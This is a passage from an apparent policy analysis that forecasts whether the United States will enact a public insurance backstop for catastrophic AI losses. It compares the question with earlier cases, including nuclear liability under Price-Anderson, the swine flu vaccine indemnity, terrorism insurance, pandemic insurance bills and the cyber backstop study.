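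Jeffrey Brown, the lead author, was open to federal help in principle. *Federal Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2002), which he wrote with Kroszner and Jenn, had concluded that a temporary programme might well be worth its costs while private insurers rebuilt their capacity. R. Glenn Hubbard, who had chaired the President's Council of Economic Advisers while Congress debated the bill, and Bruce Deal of the consultancy Analysis Group defended the act more strongly. Industry trade groups commissioned their report on what would happen to the economy if the act expired, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Study Details TRIA's Economic Impacts* (2006). Analysis Group credits TRIA with improving the market for terrorism cover and stabilising the economy by limiting what insurers could lose.

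Hillman's testimony contains a better reply than either, because it does not depend on how many projects had stalled. The main danger in 2002 was a second attack, because the losses would have fallen on businesses, employees and lenders that could not spread them as insurers do. No such attack came, and *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the government had never certified an event that would trigger the act. Lending surveys and share prices from a period without a major attack can show that the shortage of insurance did limited harm during that period, but they are little evidence of what the country would have suffered after another attack.

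For a forecast about AI, whether the attacks led Congress to act matters more than whether it was right to act, and the doubts about need strengthen the case that the attacks were the cause. Brostoff (2002), in *Report May Endanger Backstop Bill*, warned in May 2002 that the Federal Reserve's findings could cripple the campaign for a backstop. Five weeks later the Senate passed its bill by 84 votes to 14. After a loss that everyone had seen, a few dozen stalled projects and some surveys by lobby groups were enough evidence to pass it. Supporters of an AI backstop might not need better evidence after a similar loss.

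## The view that industry can win a backstop before any disaster

The Price-Anderson Act became law in September 1957, three months before the first full-scale nuclear power station in the United States started up. No accident at an American reactor had harmed the public, and insurers had never paid a large claim for one. Congress acted because the government wanted reactors and companies said they would not run them without protection against the cost of an accident.

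This is the best counterexample to the forecast that governments will create a backstop only after a disaster. After September 11, Congress heard from property owners whose projects had stalled for lack of insurance. A new technology can stall for the same reason before anything has gone wrong. If a government badly wants the technology and the few companies able to supply it refuse to go ahead uninsured, they can demand a public backstop as a condition. Whether the AI industry could do the same depends mostly on whether anyone would believe it might stop without one.

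### Why private reactors needed cover

The American government had protected its nuclear contractors since the atomic bomb project of the early 1940s, according to the Department of Energy (2021). Until 1954 it owned every reactor, so there were no private owners to hold liable. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let companies build and own reactors, but made them responsible for any damage from the nuclear fuel they leased from the government.

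The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both promote and regulate the new industry. Mazuzan and Walker, two historians at the AEC's successor agency, drew on the official files to write *Controlling the Atom* (1984). In their account, the first warning came in 1954 from Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division. He told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which handled the subject for Congress, that an accident could cost more than all the assets of any contractor or insurer. He thought companies should buy what insurance they could and the government should provide for losses above that.

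Chet Holifield, a California Democrat on the committee, complained in 1955 that companies had campaigned to be let into atomic power and were now "putting their big toe in the water" and asking for an incentive.

The Atomic Energy Commission gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its records. They reported in June 1955 that the worst possible accident, though unlikely, would be more serious than anything known in industry. No single insurer could carry the risk, so the companies formed three pools, which by May 1956 could offer roughly $60 million of cover for each reactor. Insurers had never offered any other American industry more than $15 million. But nobody thought $60 million would pay for a catastrophe, and insurers did not consider losses above that amount their responsibility.

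### What an accident might cost

Congress had to choose a size for the backstop with almost no evidence. In May 1956 AEC commissioner Willard Libby estimated that the worst accident at a medium-sized reactor would cause $50 million to $200 million in property damage. A month later the AEC corrected the figures, because Libby had measured reactors by their heat output rather than their electrical output. The upper estimate was now $900 million for a plant the size of the one General Electric was building for the utility Commonwealth Edison at Dresden, Illinois.

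The AEC then asked Brookhaven National Laboratory for a proper study, known by its document number, WASH-740. WASH-740 considered a reactor that had been running for 180 days, long enough to build up a full stock of radioactive material, about 30 miles from a large city. In the worst case, half of that material escaped into the air. Depending on the weather, the accident would kill between zero and 3,400 people, injure up to 43,000, and cause between $500,000 and $7 billion in property damage.

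They had much more trouble with the probability. Some experts refused to give a number at all. Those who did put the annual chance of such a release somewhere between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for each reactor, and the study's authors warned that the figures had no demonstrable basis in fact. The authors still used the most pessimistic one to make a comparison. With 100 reactors, a one in 100,000 chance each, and 3,000 deaths per accident, the average would be

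100 × (1/100,000) × 3,000 = 3 deaths a year

In a country of about 170 million people, that gave each person roughly a one in 50 million chance of dying in a reactor accident in any year, compared with about one in 5,000 for a car accident.

The same arithmetic helps explain why private insurance failed. Multiplying the highest damage estimate by the most pessimistic probability gives an average loss of $70,000 per reactor per year. Insurers had just quoted $250,000 a year for liability cover at Dresden, and that policy would have paid only a tiny part of a $7 billion loss. Insurers lacked the capital to cover a year with a major accident, and they could not check the experts' estimates. If those estimates were roughly right, the average cost of accidents was not what made reactors uninsurable. Proposals for an AI backstop start from a similar problem, although nobody has produced a widely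 accepted AI equivalent of WASH-740.

### The bargain in Congress

By early 1956 the companies had hardened their position. A year earlier, the head of Consolidated Edison, New York's power company, had said that the insurance problem would not slow its plans. At a private seminar that the Joint Committee held in March 1956, the same executive said the company would build its reactor but would not load fuel until the problem was solved. Other utilities said they would not even start building until then.

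A report that month by the lawyer Arthur Murphy for the industry's trade association made the request easier to grant. Murphy pointed out that the public would bear much of any uninsured loss, and argued that a government that sponsored atomic power therefore had a duty to make sure victims could collect. Until then the discussion had been mainly about protecting companies.

Most of those involved soon agreed that the government should step in, and argued about how.

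- The AEC wanted to promise unlimited cover, since no ceiling had a sound basis. Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, a former insurance executive who chaired the Joint Committee, thought Congress would never sign a blank cheque. Anderson proposed $500 million, a figure that a member of the committee's staff had chosen because it was halfway between zero and a billion.
- The president's budget office wanted companies to pay a fee, so that they would not get a subsidy for nothing. It also suggested that the government reinsure private insurers instead of indemnifying reactor owners. The insurers objected to reinsurance, and the committee dropped it.
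- Reactor owners and their suppliers wanted a limit on what they could owe. The bill capped their total liability at the private insurance plus the $500 million, and left Congress to decide on any further help.

Libby's first, lower estimates had made a $500 million ceiling seem ample. The corrected estimates exceeded the ceiling and the private cover combined, but the committee kept the ceiling.

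The bill then failed in 1956 because of a dispute that had little to do with insurance. Democrats wanted the AEC to build several reactors itself, while the administration preferred to rely on private companies. Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, a sponsor of the reactor bill, argued that the United States was in a race with Britain and the Soviet Union that it had to win. In July the House voted 203 to 191 to send the reactor bill back to committee, and the Democratic leadership retaliated by keeping the indemnity bill off the floor.

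Anderson used the delay to add three conditions to the indemnity bill. In August the AEC had approved an experimental reactor near Detroit even though its own safety advisers had doubts, and it had resisted giving Congress their report. Anderson's conditions would make the advisory committee on reactor safety a permanent body established by law, require it to publish its reports, and require the AEC to hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked all three but wanted the indemnity enough to accept them.

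McCune made the plainest threat in March 1957, saying General Electric would stop work at Dresden if Congress did not pass the bill that session. All of the company's civilian nuclear contracts let it stop work if it could not get liability protection, and McCune expected other suppliers to reach the same conclusion.

Only Holifield put up much opposition. He cited WASH-740 to argue that the bill was a large subsidy that could leave the government owing billions, and that reactors should be kept at remote sites until people understood them better. Few members came to listen. The House passed the bill on 1 July and the Senate on 16 August, with little debate, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September. The reactor fire at Windscale in England, which spread radioactive material over the surrounding farmland, happened five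 weeks later and so could not have influenced the vote.

### Would the companies have stopped?

Congress never tested the threat, and some evidence suggests that companies exaggerated it. In January 1956, a panel of outside experts told the Joint Committee that a lack of insurance could not stop anything for another two or three years, and that a federal programme should be a last resort. After the bill failed later that year, industry representatives privately assured the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, that the delay would not hold up their reactor projects. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) says only that people "generally asserted" that commercial nuclear power would need liability limits.

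But the companies' statements conflict less than they seem to. A reactor under construction cannot release radiation, so a company could keep building for years and still refuse to load the fuel. The 1956 assurances concerned a one-year delay. General Electric had also written its right to stop into its contracts, which is more convincing than testimony.

In any case, the government had little wish to test whether the companies were bluffing. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's minutes, its general counsel said staff had drafted the bill on the assumption that companies needed more protection than insurers could offer. Commissioner Murray mainly wanted to know whether the bill would remove every obstacle of that kind. The administration had also ruled out the obvious alternative of having the government build the reactors itself. And an indemnity cost nothing when it passed. Anderson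 asked why companies needed one if reactors were as safe as the commission claimed, then observed that if they were that safe, the government could promise the money without endangering its credit.

### The swine flu vaccine

Congress gave way to a similar refusal much faster in 1976. After a soldier died of swine flu at Fort Dix, New Jersey, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country before winter. Four companies would make 200 million doses. None of them had caused a disaster, but a court had recently made one of them, Wyeth, pay $200,000 to a child who caught polio after a vaccination, because the company had failed to pass on a warning. *Liability*, a chapter of Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's 1978 study for the health secretary, describes what followed.

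Insurers worried more about defending claims than about paying damages. If a small fraction of 200 million people sued, the legal costs would be enormous even if every case failed. In April, Merck's insurer warned that cover was not feasible at virtually any price. On 24 May another manufacturer, Merrell, broke off talks and demanded an indemnity for everything except its own negligence. Merrell was the smallest of the four manufacturers, but officials were counting on it for a quarter of the vaccine and decided they could not do without it. A month later the insurers' trade association told the government that no manufacturer would get cover.

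The companies kept making vaccine but would not bottle it. By late July, 100 million doses were in vats, and getting them to clinics would take weeks. Congress was hostile at first. Representative Henry Waxman asked whether insurers were trying to blackmail the public into paying higher premiums. The next chapter, *Legislation*, describes how the insurers, under pressure from televised hearings, offered several schemes, found nobody to cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer, and refused again on 30 July.

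Then, at the start of August, an unknown respiratory disease killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. For four days it looked as if it might be swine flu. Officials and congressional staff drafted a bill over a weekend, and it moved quickly at first. On 5 August laboratory tests ruled out swine flu, and a House committee promptly stopped work on the bill. Ford complained in public and telephoned the Speaker. Both chambers passed the Senate's version on 10 August, although House members did not have copies of it.

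Congress stated in Public Law 94-380 (1976) that it had to protect manufacturers to get them to take part in the swine flu vaccine programme. Anyone injured by the vaccine would sue the United States instead of the company, and the government could then recover money from a company that had been negligent. The manufacturers could make no profit on the vaccine. The White House (1976) papers on the bill show that the health secretary had wanted the arrangement to set no precedent for smaller programmes, but budget officials warned President Ford that it might. Congress later protected vaccine makers again, with a 1986 law for childhood vaccines and a 2005 law for emergencies such as pandemics.

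The scare in Pennsylvania got the bill moving, so this backstop did follow a shock of sorts. But the scare had nothing to do with vaccines and cost vaccine insurers nothing. The approaching flu season forced Congress to act.

The expected epidemic never came, and the government halted vaccinations in December after some recipients developed a form of paralysis. GAO's *Updated Audit of Selected Aspects of the Swine Flu Program* counted more than 3,000 claims by the end of 1978, seeking nearly $3.2 billion. The government had paid only 11 of them by then, for a total of $36,600, though it paid tens of millions of dollars in later years. The insurers had been right about the number of claims, but the government could afford the losses it had taken on.

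### Commercial rockets after Challenger

The third case is less clear. In November 1988 Congress amended the Commercial Space Launch Act to share the risk of rocket accidents. A launch company had to insure itself against the largest loss that regulators thought reasonably likely, up to $500 million for harm to outsiders. The government would pay the next $1.5 billion of successful claims, but only if Congress then voted the money, so the promise was weaker than a true indemnity. No American commercial launch had injured a member of the public, so the law looks like another example of an industry winning protection in advance.

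A disaster had nevertheless created much of the industry's leverage. NASA had been launching commercial satellites on the space shuttle at low prices, which left private rocket companies with little business. After the shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986 and killed its crew of seven, President Reagan took the shuttle out of that market. The government now needed the private rockets it had been competing against, and three large manufacturers, General Dynamics, Martin Marietta and McDonnell Douglas, could supply them. Unlike September 11, which nearly drove insurers out of terrorism cover, Challenger did not bankrupt insurers or drive them out of liability cover.

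Foreign competition mattered at least as much. Europe's Arianespace was winning the satellite business that the shuttle had given up, and the French state covered Arianespace's liability above a fixed sum. China was also offering cheap launches. American companies could therefore ask Congress to match what a rival already had, which is easier than asking for something new. A 1972 treaty had also made the United States liable for damage that rockets launched from its territory caused in other countries. The 1988 law is reasonable evidence that a backstop can precede the accidents it covers, but it does little to show that industry bargaining was enough by itself.

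### What gave the companies leverage

| | Reactors, 1957 | Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | Commercial rockets, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat not to proceed | General Electric would stop building, and utilities would not load fuel | Manufacturers left the vaccine in vats | Companies said that open-ended liability could keep them out of the market |
| A state that wanted the product | The AEC had a legal duty to promote atomic power | The president had promised vaccine for everyone | The shuttle no longer carried commercial satellites |
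| Few firms | A handful of suppliers and utilities | Four manufacturers | Three large rocket makers |
| A rival abroad | Britain and the Soviet Union | None, but the flu season set a deadline | Arianespace, with French state cover, and China |

The vaccine case shows that industry can win a backstop without a foreign rival. A rival gives the government a reason not to delay, but a deadline can do that just as well.

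The table doesn't show that the companies behind the first two threats would have lost little by walking away, which made those threats believable. In both cases the government wanted the product more than the firms did. Nuclear power was not yet competitive with coal, and utilities were building reactors partly because the government urged them to. The vaccine makers were working at no profit.

### Why AI developers would struggle to make the same threat

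Two of the conditions clearly hold for AI in the United States. The government wants the industry, and its July 2025 AI strategy was titled *Winning the Race*. Supply is also concentrated, since three developers account for most of the business market.

An industry seeking a backstop before a disaster needs a credible threat to stop work without one, and AI developers lack it. They have already released their models without full insurance, as OpenAI's limited cover and Anthropic's warning to investors show. If either company told Congress that it could not proceed without a backstop, Congress could point out that the company had already done so for years.

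Stopping would also cost an AI developer far more than it would have cost General Electric. The developer would lose its revenue, and its customers would move to a competitor within days. It would also worry, as its government does, that delay would help a foreign rival. Developers release new models every few months, each somewhat more capable than the last, so there is no equivalent of loading the fuel, a single moment when a safe object becomes dangerous and everyone can see who has refused to go further.

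Some AI developers also have less to fear from a catastrophe than General Electric did. General Electric made jet engines and household appliances too, and a reactor accident could have wiped out the profits from all its businesses. A company whose whole value lies in AI can lose no more than its own assets, and victims bear any losses beyond that. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) adds that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks, since they will have spent less time and money on caution. Such companies are unlikely to refuse to proceed without a backstop. Google and Microsoft are more like General Electric because they have much more to lose outside AI, but they have not held back either.

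Legislators could create the missing threat by accident. Trout proposes making developers strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a cap, and requiring them to insure that liability. In a later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Trout argues that a specialised insurer for a few large developers is unlikely to form unless the law requires such cover. Suppose a legislature made $20 billion of insurance a condition of releasing a frontier model (one of the most capable models available), and insurers could find only $2 billion. Developers could not legally release their models, and they could credibly ask the state to cover the other $18 billion. But the legislature could instead lower the requirement, which would be simpler and would not commit public money.

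### Whether customers could hold back instead

The best reply to these objections is that AI's customers could make the threat instead of its developers. In 1957 the electric utilities were General Electric's customers, and their refusal to run reactors mattered as much as its refusal to build them. Hospitals, banks and manufacturers that use AI have existing businesses to protect, so, unlike a start-up, they are not judgment-proof. They can also decline to use an AI agent without giving up their main source of income. If insurers applied their exclusions widely, a hospital's board might decide that the savings from an agent were not worth the risk of an uninsured lawsuit.

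Trout and colleagues make a version of this argument. They expect that businesses will need confidence in AI agents to adopt them at scale, and think this confidence will depend partly on insurers. They also link businesses' caution about adopting AI with their demand for AI insurance.

Businesses' behavior so far suggests otherwise. Trout and colleagues also report that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300 percent in 2025, a year in which hardly any insurance policy mentioned AI. Only one in five companies said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Firms that buy agents before working out how to supervise them are probably not waiting for insurance. Silent cover may explain some of their confidence, in which case we can infer little from growth in 2025 about how they would behave if their policies excluded AI. Adoption figures from sectors where insurers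 have applied the exclusions would be better evidence than any survey of what buyers want.

Even if customers did hold back, they would lack the leverage of Merrell, a vaccine maker that could endanger a national programme by itself. The AI industry does not depend on any single hospital. If thousands of customers each decided to wait, the result would look like slow sales, which a legislator could blame on many other causes.

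Developers would notice first, and they could respond without the government. They already promise to cover copyright claims against their customers, and they could extend that promise to other losses to keep selling. This would satisfy a customer worried about a $5 million mistake, but it would not help with a fault that harmed thousands of customers at once, because the developer could not pay out more than it was worth. Developers and customers would then have a common reason to approach the government, and three or four large companies could speak for the rest. This is the most plausible way for industry to win a general backstop before a disaster, but it requires exclusions to spread, customers to care about them, and developers' own promises to prove inadequate.

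A narrower bargain, with the government as the customer, is more plausible. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system. A government might want a developer to run such a model on the control systems of power stations and hospitals before an attacker did. The developer would earn little from this work compared with its ordinary sales, and one mistake could shut down a regional grid. It could refuse as credibly as the vaccine makers did, and the government might have only two or three other companies to ask. The US government would not always need a new law, because Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, already allows it to indemnify defence contractors for unusually hazardous work. But such an indemnity would cover only a handful of contracts, so a hospital that bought an AI agent to schedule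 medication would still rely on its own insurer.

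## The view that no AI backstop will be enacted

Forecasts that a disaster or an industry bargain will lead to a law assume that private insurance will leave a gap and that legislators will agree to fill it. People who expect no AI backstop give three reasons, any one of which would be enough if it proved right. Private insurers may come to cover AI losses by themselves. Congress may fail to agree on a scheme even after a catastrophe. Governments may also prefer to help victims after a loss without having promised to do so beforehand.

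### Whether private insurers will cover enough

Abraham and Sharkey, two American law professors, predict that fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or wrong. They point out that silent cover already pays for AI liability, and they expect policies that name AI to grow from today's tiny base. Cyber insurance began that way and is now, by their figure, a $16.6 billion business in the United States. They also object to treating AI liability as a single risk. An insurer that cannot price copyright claims against a developer may have no trouble pricing injuries caused by a warehouse robot.

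Only one policy has to pay for an injury, so counting the policies that exclude a risk can overstate the gap in cover. The Geneva Association adapted an Aon analysis that set 14 kinds of AI risk against eight common types of business policy and found 90 of the 112 combinations excluded. CSIS calls the result a map of what insurance does not cover, but it also notes that liability policies still covered bodily injury and damage to tangible property, cyber policies covered privacy breaches, and employment policies covered discrimination by hiring tools. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and also found a mixture of named cover, silent cover and exclusion.

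AI exclusions may also protect insurers less than they appear to. If criminals break into a company's network, it may be impossible to show whether AI wrote their malware. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) suggests that insurers could struggle to exclude AI in such cases.

Abraham and Sharkey dated their draft 4 November 2025, two months before ISO's exclusions took effect. The exclusions since then do not refute their view, because insurers also removed cyber risks from ordinary policies while a separate market for cyber insurance grew. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why it would differ from earlier risks. CSIS, which wants a staged backstop for AI, says insurers eventually covered workplace injuries, cars, pollution and cyberattacks, with safety conditions attached.

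One argument for a backstop is that private AI insurance may develop too slowly. CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and companies are adopting AI much faster than that. Removing silent cyber cover, a narrower task, still took several years after Lloyd's of London told insurers in 2019 to state whether their policies covered cyber losses. Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI* doubts that the same approach will work for AI. Kenneally (2026), in *Artificial Insurance*, found that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies left companies exposed to significant AI harms. But a slow market justifies temporary help at most, and Congress could wait for it to mature.

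The more serious answer is that cyber insurance has grown without solving the problem that an AI backstop would address. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, set out the evidence in a comment to the US Treasury, *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report* (2026). FDD puts cyber premiums at just over $14 billion, less than Abraham and Sharkey's figure, and says that American premiums fell by 7 percent in 2024. American insurers' cyber claims came to about $3 billion in 2023, while White House economists estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the country $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. The years differ and such estimates are rough, but insurance seems to pay for only a few percent of the harm.

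Cyber insurance pays for even less of the worst harm. GAO's *Cyber Insurance* (2022) found that insurers were excluding cyber warfare and infrastructure failures, the events most likely to affect thousands of customers at once. Trout thinks insurers are almost certain to exclude catastrophic AI risks if the law lets them. If AI insurance grows the way cyber insurance did, it could cover chatbot errors, biased hiring tools and injured workers but exclude losses from a fault in a model that thousands of companies share.

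Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about most AI liability, but public backstops are meant for only the worst losses. Even so, the cyber market offers some support for their broader conclusion. For two decades, businesses have bought software, moved their data to three large cloud companies and grown without a public promise to cover the worst case. If they are equally unconcerned about AI, few will press legislators for a backstop.

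The argument would look much weaker if specialist insurers kept their limits at 2026 levels through several years of renewals while large businesses tried to buy more cover. It would also be weaker if the new policies kept excluding failures at the model provider. If insurers sold several hundred million dollars of cover per customer, including cover for failures of models that many customers share, that would be good evidence that no backstop was needed.

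### How the pandemic backstop failed

Covid-19 cost American businesses far more than September 11 had, and Congress created no backstop for the next pandemic. This is the best evidence that lawmakers may not create a backstop even after a catastrophe that insurance fails to pay for.

Many firms held business interruption insurance, which replaces income while a business cannot open. Nearly all of these policies required physical damage, such as a fire, and insurers had begun excluding viruses after the SARS outbreak of 2002–04. Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Pandemic Business Interruption Insurance* (2021) reports that businesses had filed about 210,000 claims related to the pandemic by November 2020. Insurers had closed 84 percent of them without paying, and had paid $420 million in total. (One of the committee's chairs was R. Glenn Hubbard, who had defended the terrorism act.)

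On 26 May 2020, Representative Carolyn Maloney, a New York Democrat, introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, modelled on TRIA. The comparison below comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Insurance and Unexpected Risks* (2020).

| | Terrorism act, as of 2020 | Pandemic bill |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | Had to offer cover | Could choose whether to join |
| Total insured losses in a year before the state paid | $200 million | $250 million |
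| Each insurer's deductible | 20 percent of its relevant premiums | 5 percent |
| State's share above the deductible | 80 percent | 95 percent |
| Annual limit on losses | $100 billion | $750 billion |
| Recoupment | In some cases | None |

The pandemic bill was more generous to insurers in almost every way, and their trade associations opposed it. The sums were still too large for them. If losses reached the annual limit, insurers as a group would owe at least

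$0.25 billion + 5% × $750 billion = $37.75 billion

and their deductibles would add to that. American property and casualty insurers had earned $66.2 billion in 2019. The limit also applied to a single calendar year, and a pandemic can last for several. Since joining was voluntary, each insurer had to worry that few others would, which would leave it with a larger share of the losses. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation thought that the programme might attract nobody at all.

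Three associations of insurers and agents called pandemics "inherently uninsurable" in the American Property Casualty Insurance Association's *Insurance Trades Unveil Federal Pandemic Solution*. They wanted the government to sell pandemic cover directly to businesses, with the option of buying private reinsurance. Executives at Chubb, Farmers and Marsh thought insurers could handle the risk, and Chubb published its own plan. Democrats also had a plan, so Congress had three rival schemes to choose from. House Republicans showed little enthusiasm for either the Democrats' plan or the associations', according to Bloomberg Law.

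The *Pandemic Risk Insurance Act of 2020* had 30 sponsors, all Democrats, and died in committee (LegiScan, 2020). The committee did discuss pandemic losses at a hearing that November. Lehmann (2020), an insurance analyst who had often warned the committee that public insurance encourages risk-taking, testified that only the federal government had the resources to help with such losses.

Maloney tried again in November 2021 with a bill that would have required insurers to offer cover, according to Kramer Levin's *Reintroduced PRIA Legislation Would Provide Federal Backstop for Future Pandemics*. The Business Continuity Coalition, a group of business policyholders, still supported the bill in February 2022 but preferred its own plan, which took account of insurers' worries about many claims arriving together. The coalition also wanted an option to pay businesses a preset sum as soon as a pandemic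 began (BCC 2022). Congress did not pass Maloney's new bill either.

Insurers' position explains much of the difference between 2001 and 2020. In 2001 they could not easily drop terrorism cover everywhere, so they wanted government help. By 2020 most had already excluded viruses, and a backstop would have drawn them back into a risk they had escaped. Many lenders had required terrorism insurance, but lenders were not insisting on pandemic cover. The Congressional Research Service adds that people in 2001 expected more attacks, while nobody could say whether Covid-19 was the first of several pandemics or a once-in-a-century event.

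If insurers apply their approved AI exclusions widely before a disaster, they may have as little reason to campaign for a public scheme as they did in 2020.

The main limit of the analogy is the difference in size. APCIA estimated small businesses' losses at $255–431 billion a month, though it made the estimate early in the pandemic, when closures were at their worst, and had an interest in showing that insurers could not pay. One month at that rate would be several times the $100 billion of direct damage in the AI disaster that Trout and colleagues describe. GAO's *Pandemic Risk* (2023) reports wide agreement that insurers could bear only a small share of a loss of more than $1 trillion. They could bear a useful share of $100 billion, which is also the annual limit of the terrorism programme, so an AI disaster of that size would be much easier to fit into a scheme that insurers were willing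 to join.

### Floods, hurricanes and earthquakes

Congress has been turning down backstops for natural disasters for much longer. It did pass one in 1956, the year after two hurricanes flooded much of the north-eastern United States. The Federal Flood Insurance Act allowed a new agency to sell subsidised flood policies and reinsure private insurers that sold their own. But in 1957 Congress refused to fund the programme, and the agency closed without insuring anyone.

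The 1956 flood insurance act became law but did nothing for homeowners whose houses flooded. An AI law could fail in the same way if it left funding to a later vote, as the 1988 law on rocket launches did. Twelve years after the 1956 act, Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program, which still exists. A forecast that no AI backstop will ever pass has to allow for a similar second attempt.

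Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and the Northridge earthquake in California in 1994 each caused record insured losses for their type of disaster, and some insurers stopped selling home insurance in Florida and California. Members of Congress from the exposed states then began another long campaign, introducing one bill after another for federal catastrophe reinsurance. Under the Homeowners' Insurance Availability Act, the Treasury would have auctioned reinsurance against the most extreme disasters. A House committee approved a version in 1999, but the full House never voted on it. In 2007 the House passed a related bill, the Homeowners' Defense Act, by 258 votes to 155, but it died in the Senate.

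These bills had two problems that an AI bill might share. Most legislators represented places with few hurricanes or earthquakes, and could see the scheme as a subsidy from their voters to owners of beach houses. The insurance shortage that had prompted the bills also eased before Congress had one ready. Investors put billions of dollars into new reinsurers in Bermuda after Hurricane Andrew, and Florida and California set up their own public schemes.

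Regional resentment would be weaker for AI because companies everywhere use the same models, although voters might resent a subsidy to a few rich developers just as much. New capital could be a more serious obstacle to a backstop. If enough reinsurers returned to AI within two or three years of a disaster, even at high prices, the problem would become less urgent before a slow legislature acted.

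Federal catastrophe reinsurance still has supporters. In March 2026, three economists proposed a public reinsurer called US Re in a paper for the Hamilton Project, part of the Brookings Institution. US Re would sell coverage for extremely severe natural catastrophes to home insurers and reinsurers, according to Insurance Journal's *Is a Federal Reinsurance Backstop the Answer to Home Insurance Challenges?* (2026). The economists expect the government to cover such losses at a lower and steadier cost than private reinsurers can.

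APCIA objected at once. Its vice president Dave Snyder said that a backstop would not address the causes of high premiums, such as poor building codes and expensive lawsuits, and that prices were already stabilising. APCIA's members sell home insurance and would be customers of US Re so, as with the pandemic bill, the industry opposed a public scheme meant to help it.

### Four years of studying a cyber backstop

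Cyber insurance is the closest parallel to AI, and the US government has been considering a backstop for it since June 2022. That month the Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency decide whether catastrophic cyberattacks called for a federal insurance response, and report to Congress. GAO had found estimates of losses from a single severe incident that ranged from $2.8 billion to $1 trillion, according to Leader's Edge's *Backstopping Losses*. The federal terrorism insurance programme would pay for an attack only if the Treasury secretary certified it as terrorism, which many destructive attacks would not be.

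Both agencies agreed and began work. The Treasury asked for public comments in September 2022 and received 55. In November 2023 Graham Steele, the assistant secretary in charge, announced a "tentative conclusion" that any backstop should focus on catastrophic risk, as reported in Claims Journal's *Federal Cyber Insurance Backstop Is Warranted With Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2023). A month later the agencies finished their first phase, on whether a response was warranted, and moved on to what form it might take, according to Federal Insurance Office (2024). At a conference they held in May 2024, Steele said that a well-designed backstop could deal with extreme events, but a poorly designed one could make companies careless about foreseeable risks (a Federal Insurance Office presentation summarises the speech).

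Progress then slowed. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. This was a small example of the correlated failure that the agencies were studying, but it did not lead to a recommendation. By April 2026 the Treasury was still monitoring the market and had not told GAO when it would finish. Its request for comments in March had concerned a narrower question, cyber losses from terrorism. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), published in June, describes the office's work on the cyber market as "ongoing" on its contents page.

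FDD wanted the Treasury to use that report to recommend a separate cyber programme, in which insurers would keep part of each loss and have to share incident data to join. It conceded that cyber insurance was an active market and was not in the crisis that terrorism insurance had been in when Congress acted. The lack of a crisis may explain the delay better than any opposition does, because officials accepted that there was a problem but nothing forced them to choose a solution.

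The cyber study shows how little progress governments can make toward a backstop without a catastrophe. It does not show that politics would defeat a backstop after one, because no cyber catastrophe on that scale has happened. The study is still a discouraging precedent for AI, since many of the same officials would need to solve a similar problem with even less claims data.

TRIA is a counterexample to the argument from political failure, but insurers, lenders and property owners had all lobbied for it. An AI bill with sponsors from both parties and the support of both insurers and their customers would be strong evidence that Congress could agree this time. A Treasury recommendation for a cyber backstop would be weaker evidence, but it would end the longest of the delays.

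### Why governments may prefer to pay afterwards

Congress helped businesses in 2020. It passed relief laws worth about $4.6 trillion, of which some $1.2 trillion went to small businesses as loans and grants. Insurers had favoured this approach from the start. In March 2020 their associations joined retailers, hotels, property owners and others in asking President Trump for a federal fund to compensate businesses and their employees. APCIA later told New York legislators that the proposals with the most support would put more money into existing relief programmes and a fund of this kind. Congress put a great deal of money into the existing programmes but never created the fund.

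In 1975 James Buchanan described the "Samaritan's dilemma", in which someone known to be generous gives others a reason not to provide for themselves. A government wants businesses to insure against disasters, so it has good reason to say beforehand that it will not rescue the uninsured. After a disaster, it is too late for the threat to make anyone insure, and carrying it out would only ruin people whom voters want to help, so the government pays. Businesses expect this and do not believe the threat. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used a similar example in 1977. A government may announce that it will not build dams to protect houses on a flood plain, but people who expect it to relent will build there anyway, and then it will relent.

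Suppose a company faces a 1 percent chance each year of losing $10 million in an AI failure that also hits thousands of others. Its average loss is $100,000 a year. It would pay up to $150,000 for full cover, because an uninsured loss could ruin it, so it buys a policy that costs $130,000. Now suppose it comes to believe that after such a disaster there is an 80 percent chance that the government would pay half the losses of uninsured companies. That prospect is worth

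1% × 80% × $5 million = $40,000 a year

to a company without insurance. It will now pay no more than about $110,000 for a policy, and it stops buying. Every company that makes this choice adds to the number of uninsured victims, which makes relief harder to refuse.

If few companies buy cover for catastrophic AI losses, insurers have little of that risk to pass on and no strong reason to ask for public reinsurance. Legislators also have little to gain by creating a backstop in advance, because it exposes them to complaints about subsidies before anyone has received money to be grateful for. If they wait until after a disaster, the money goes to victims the public already knows about.

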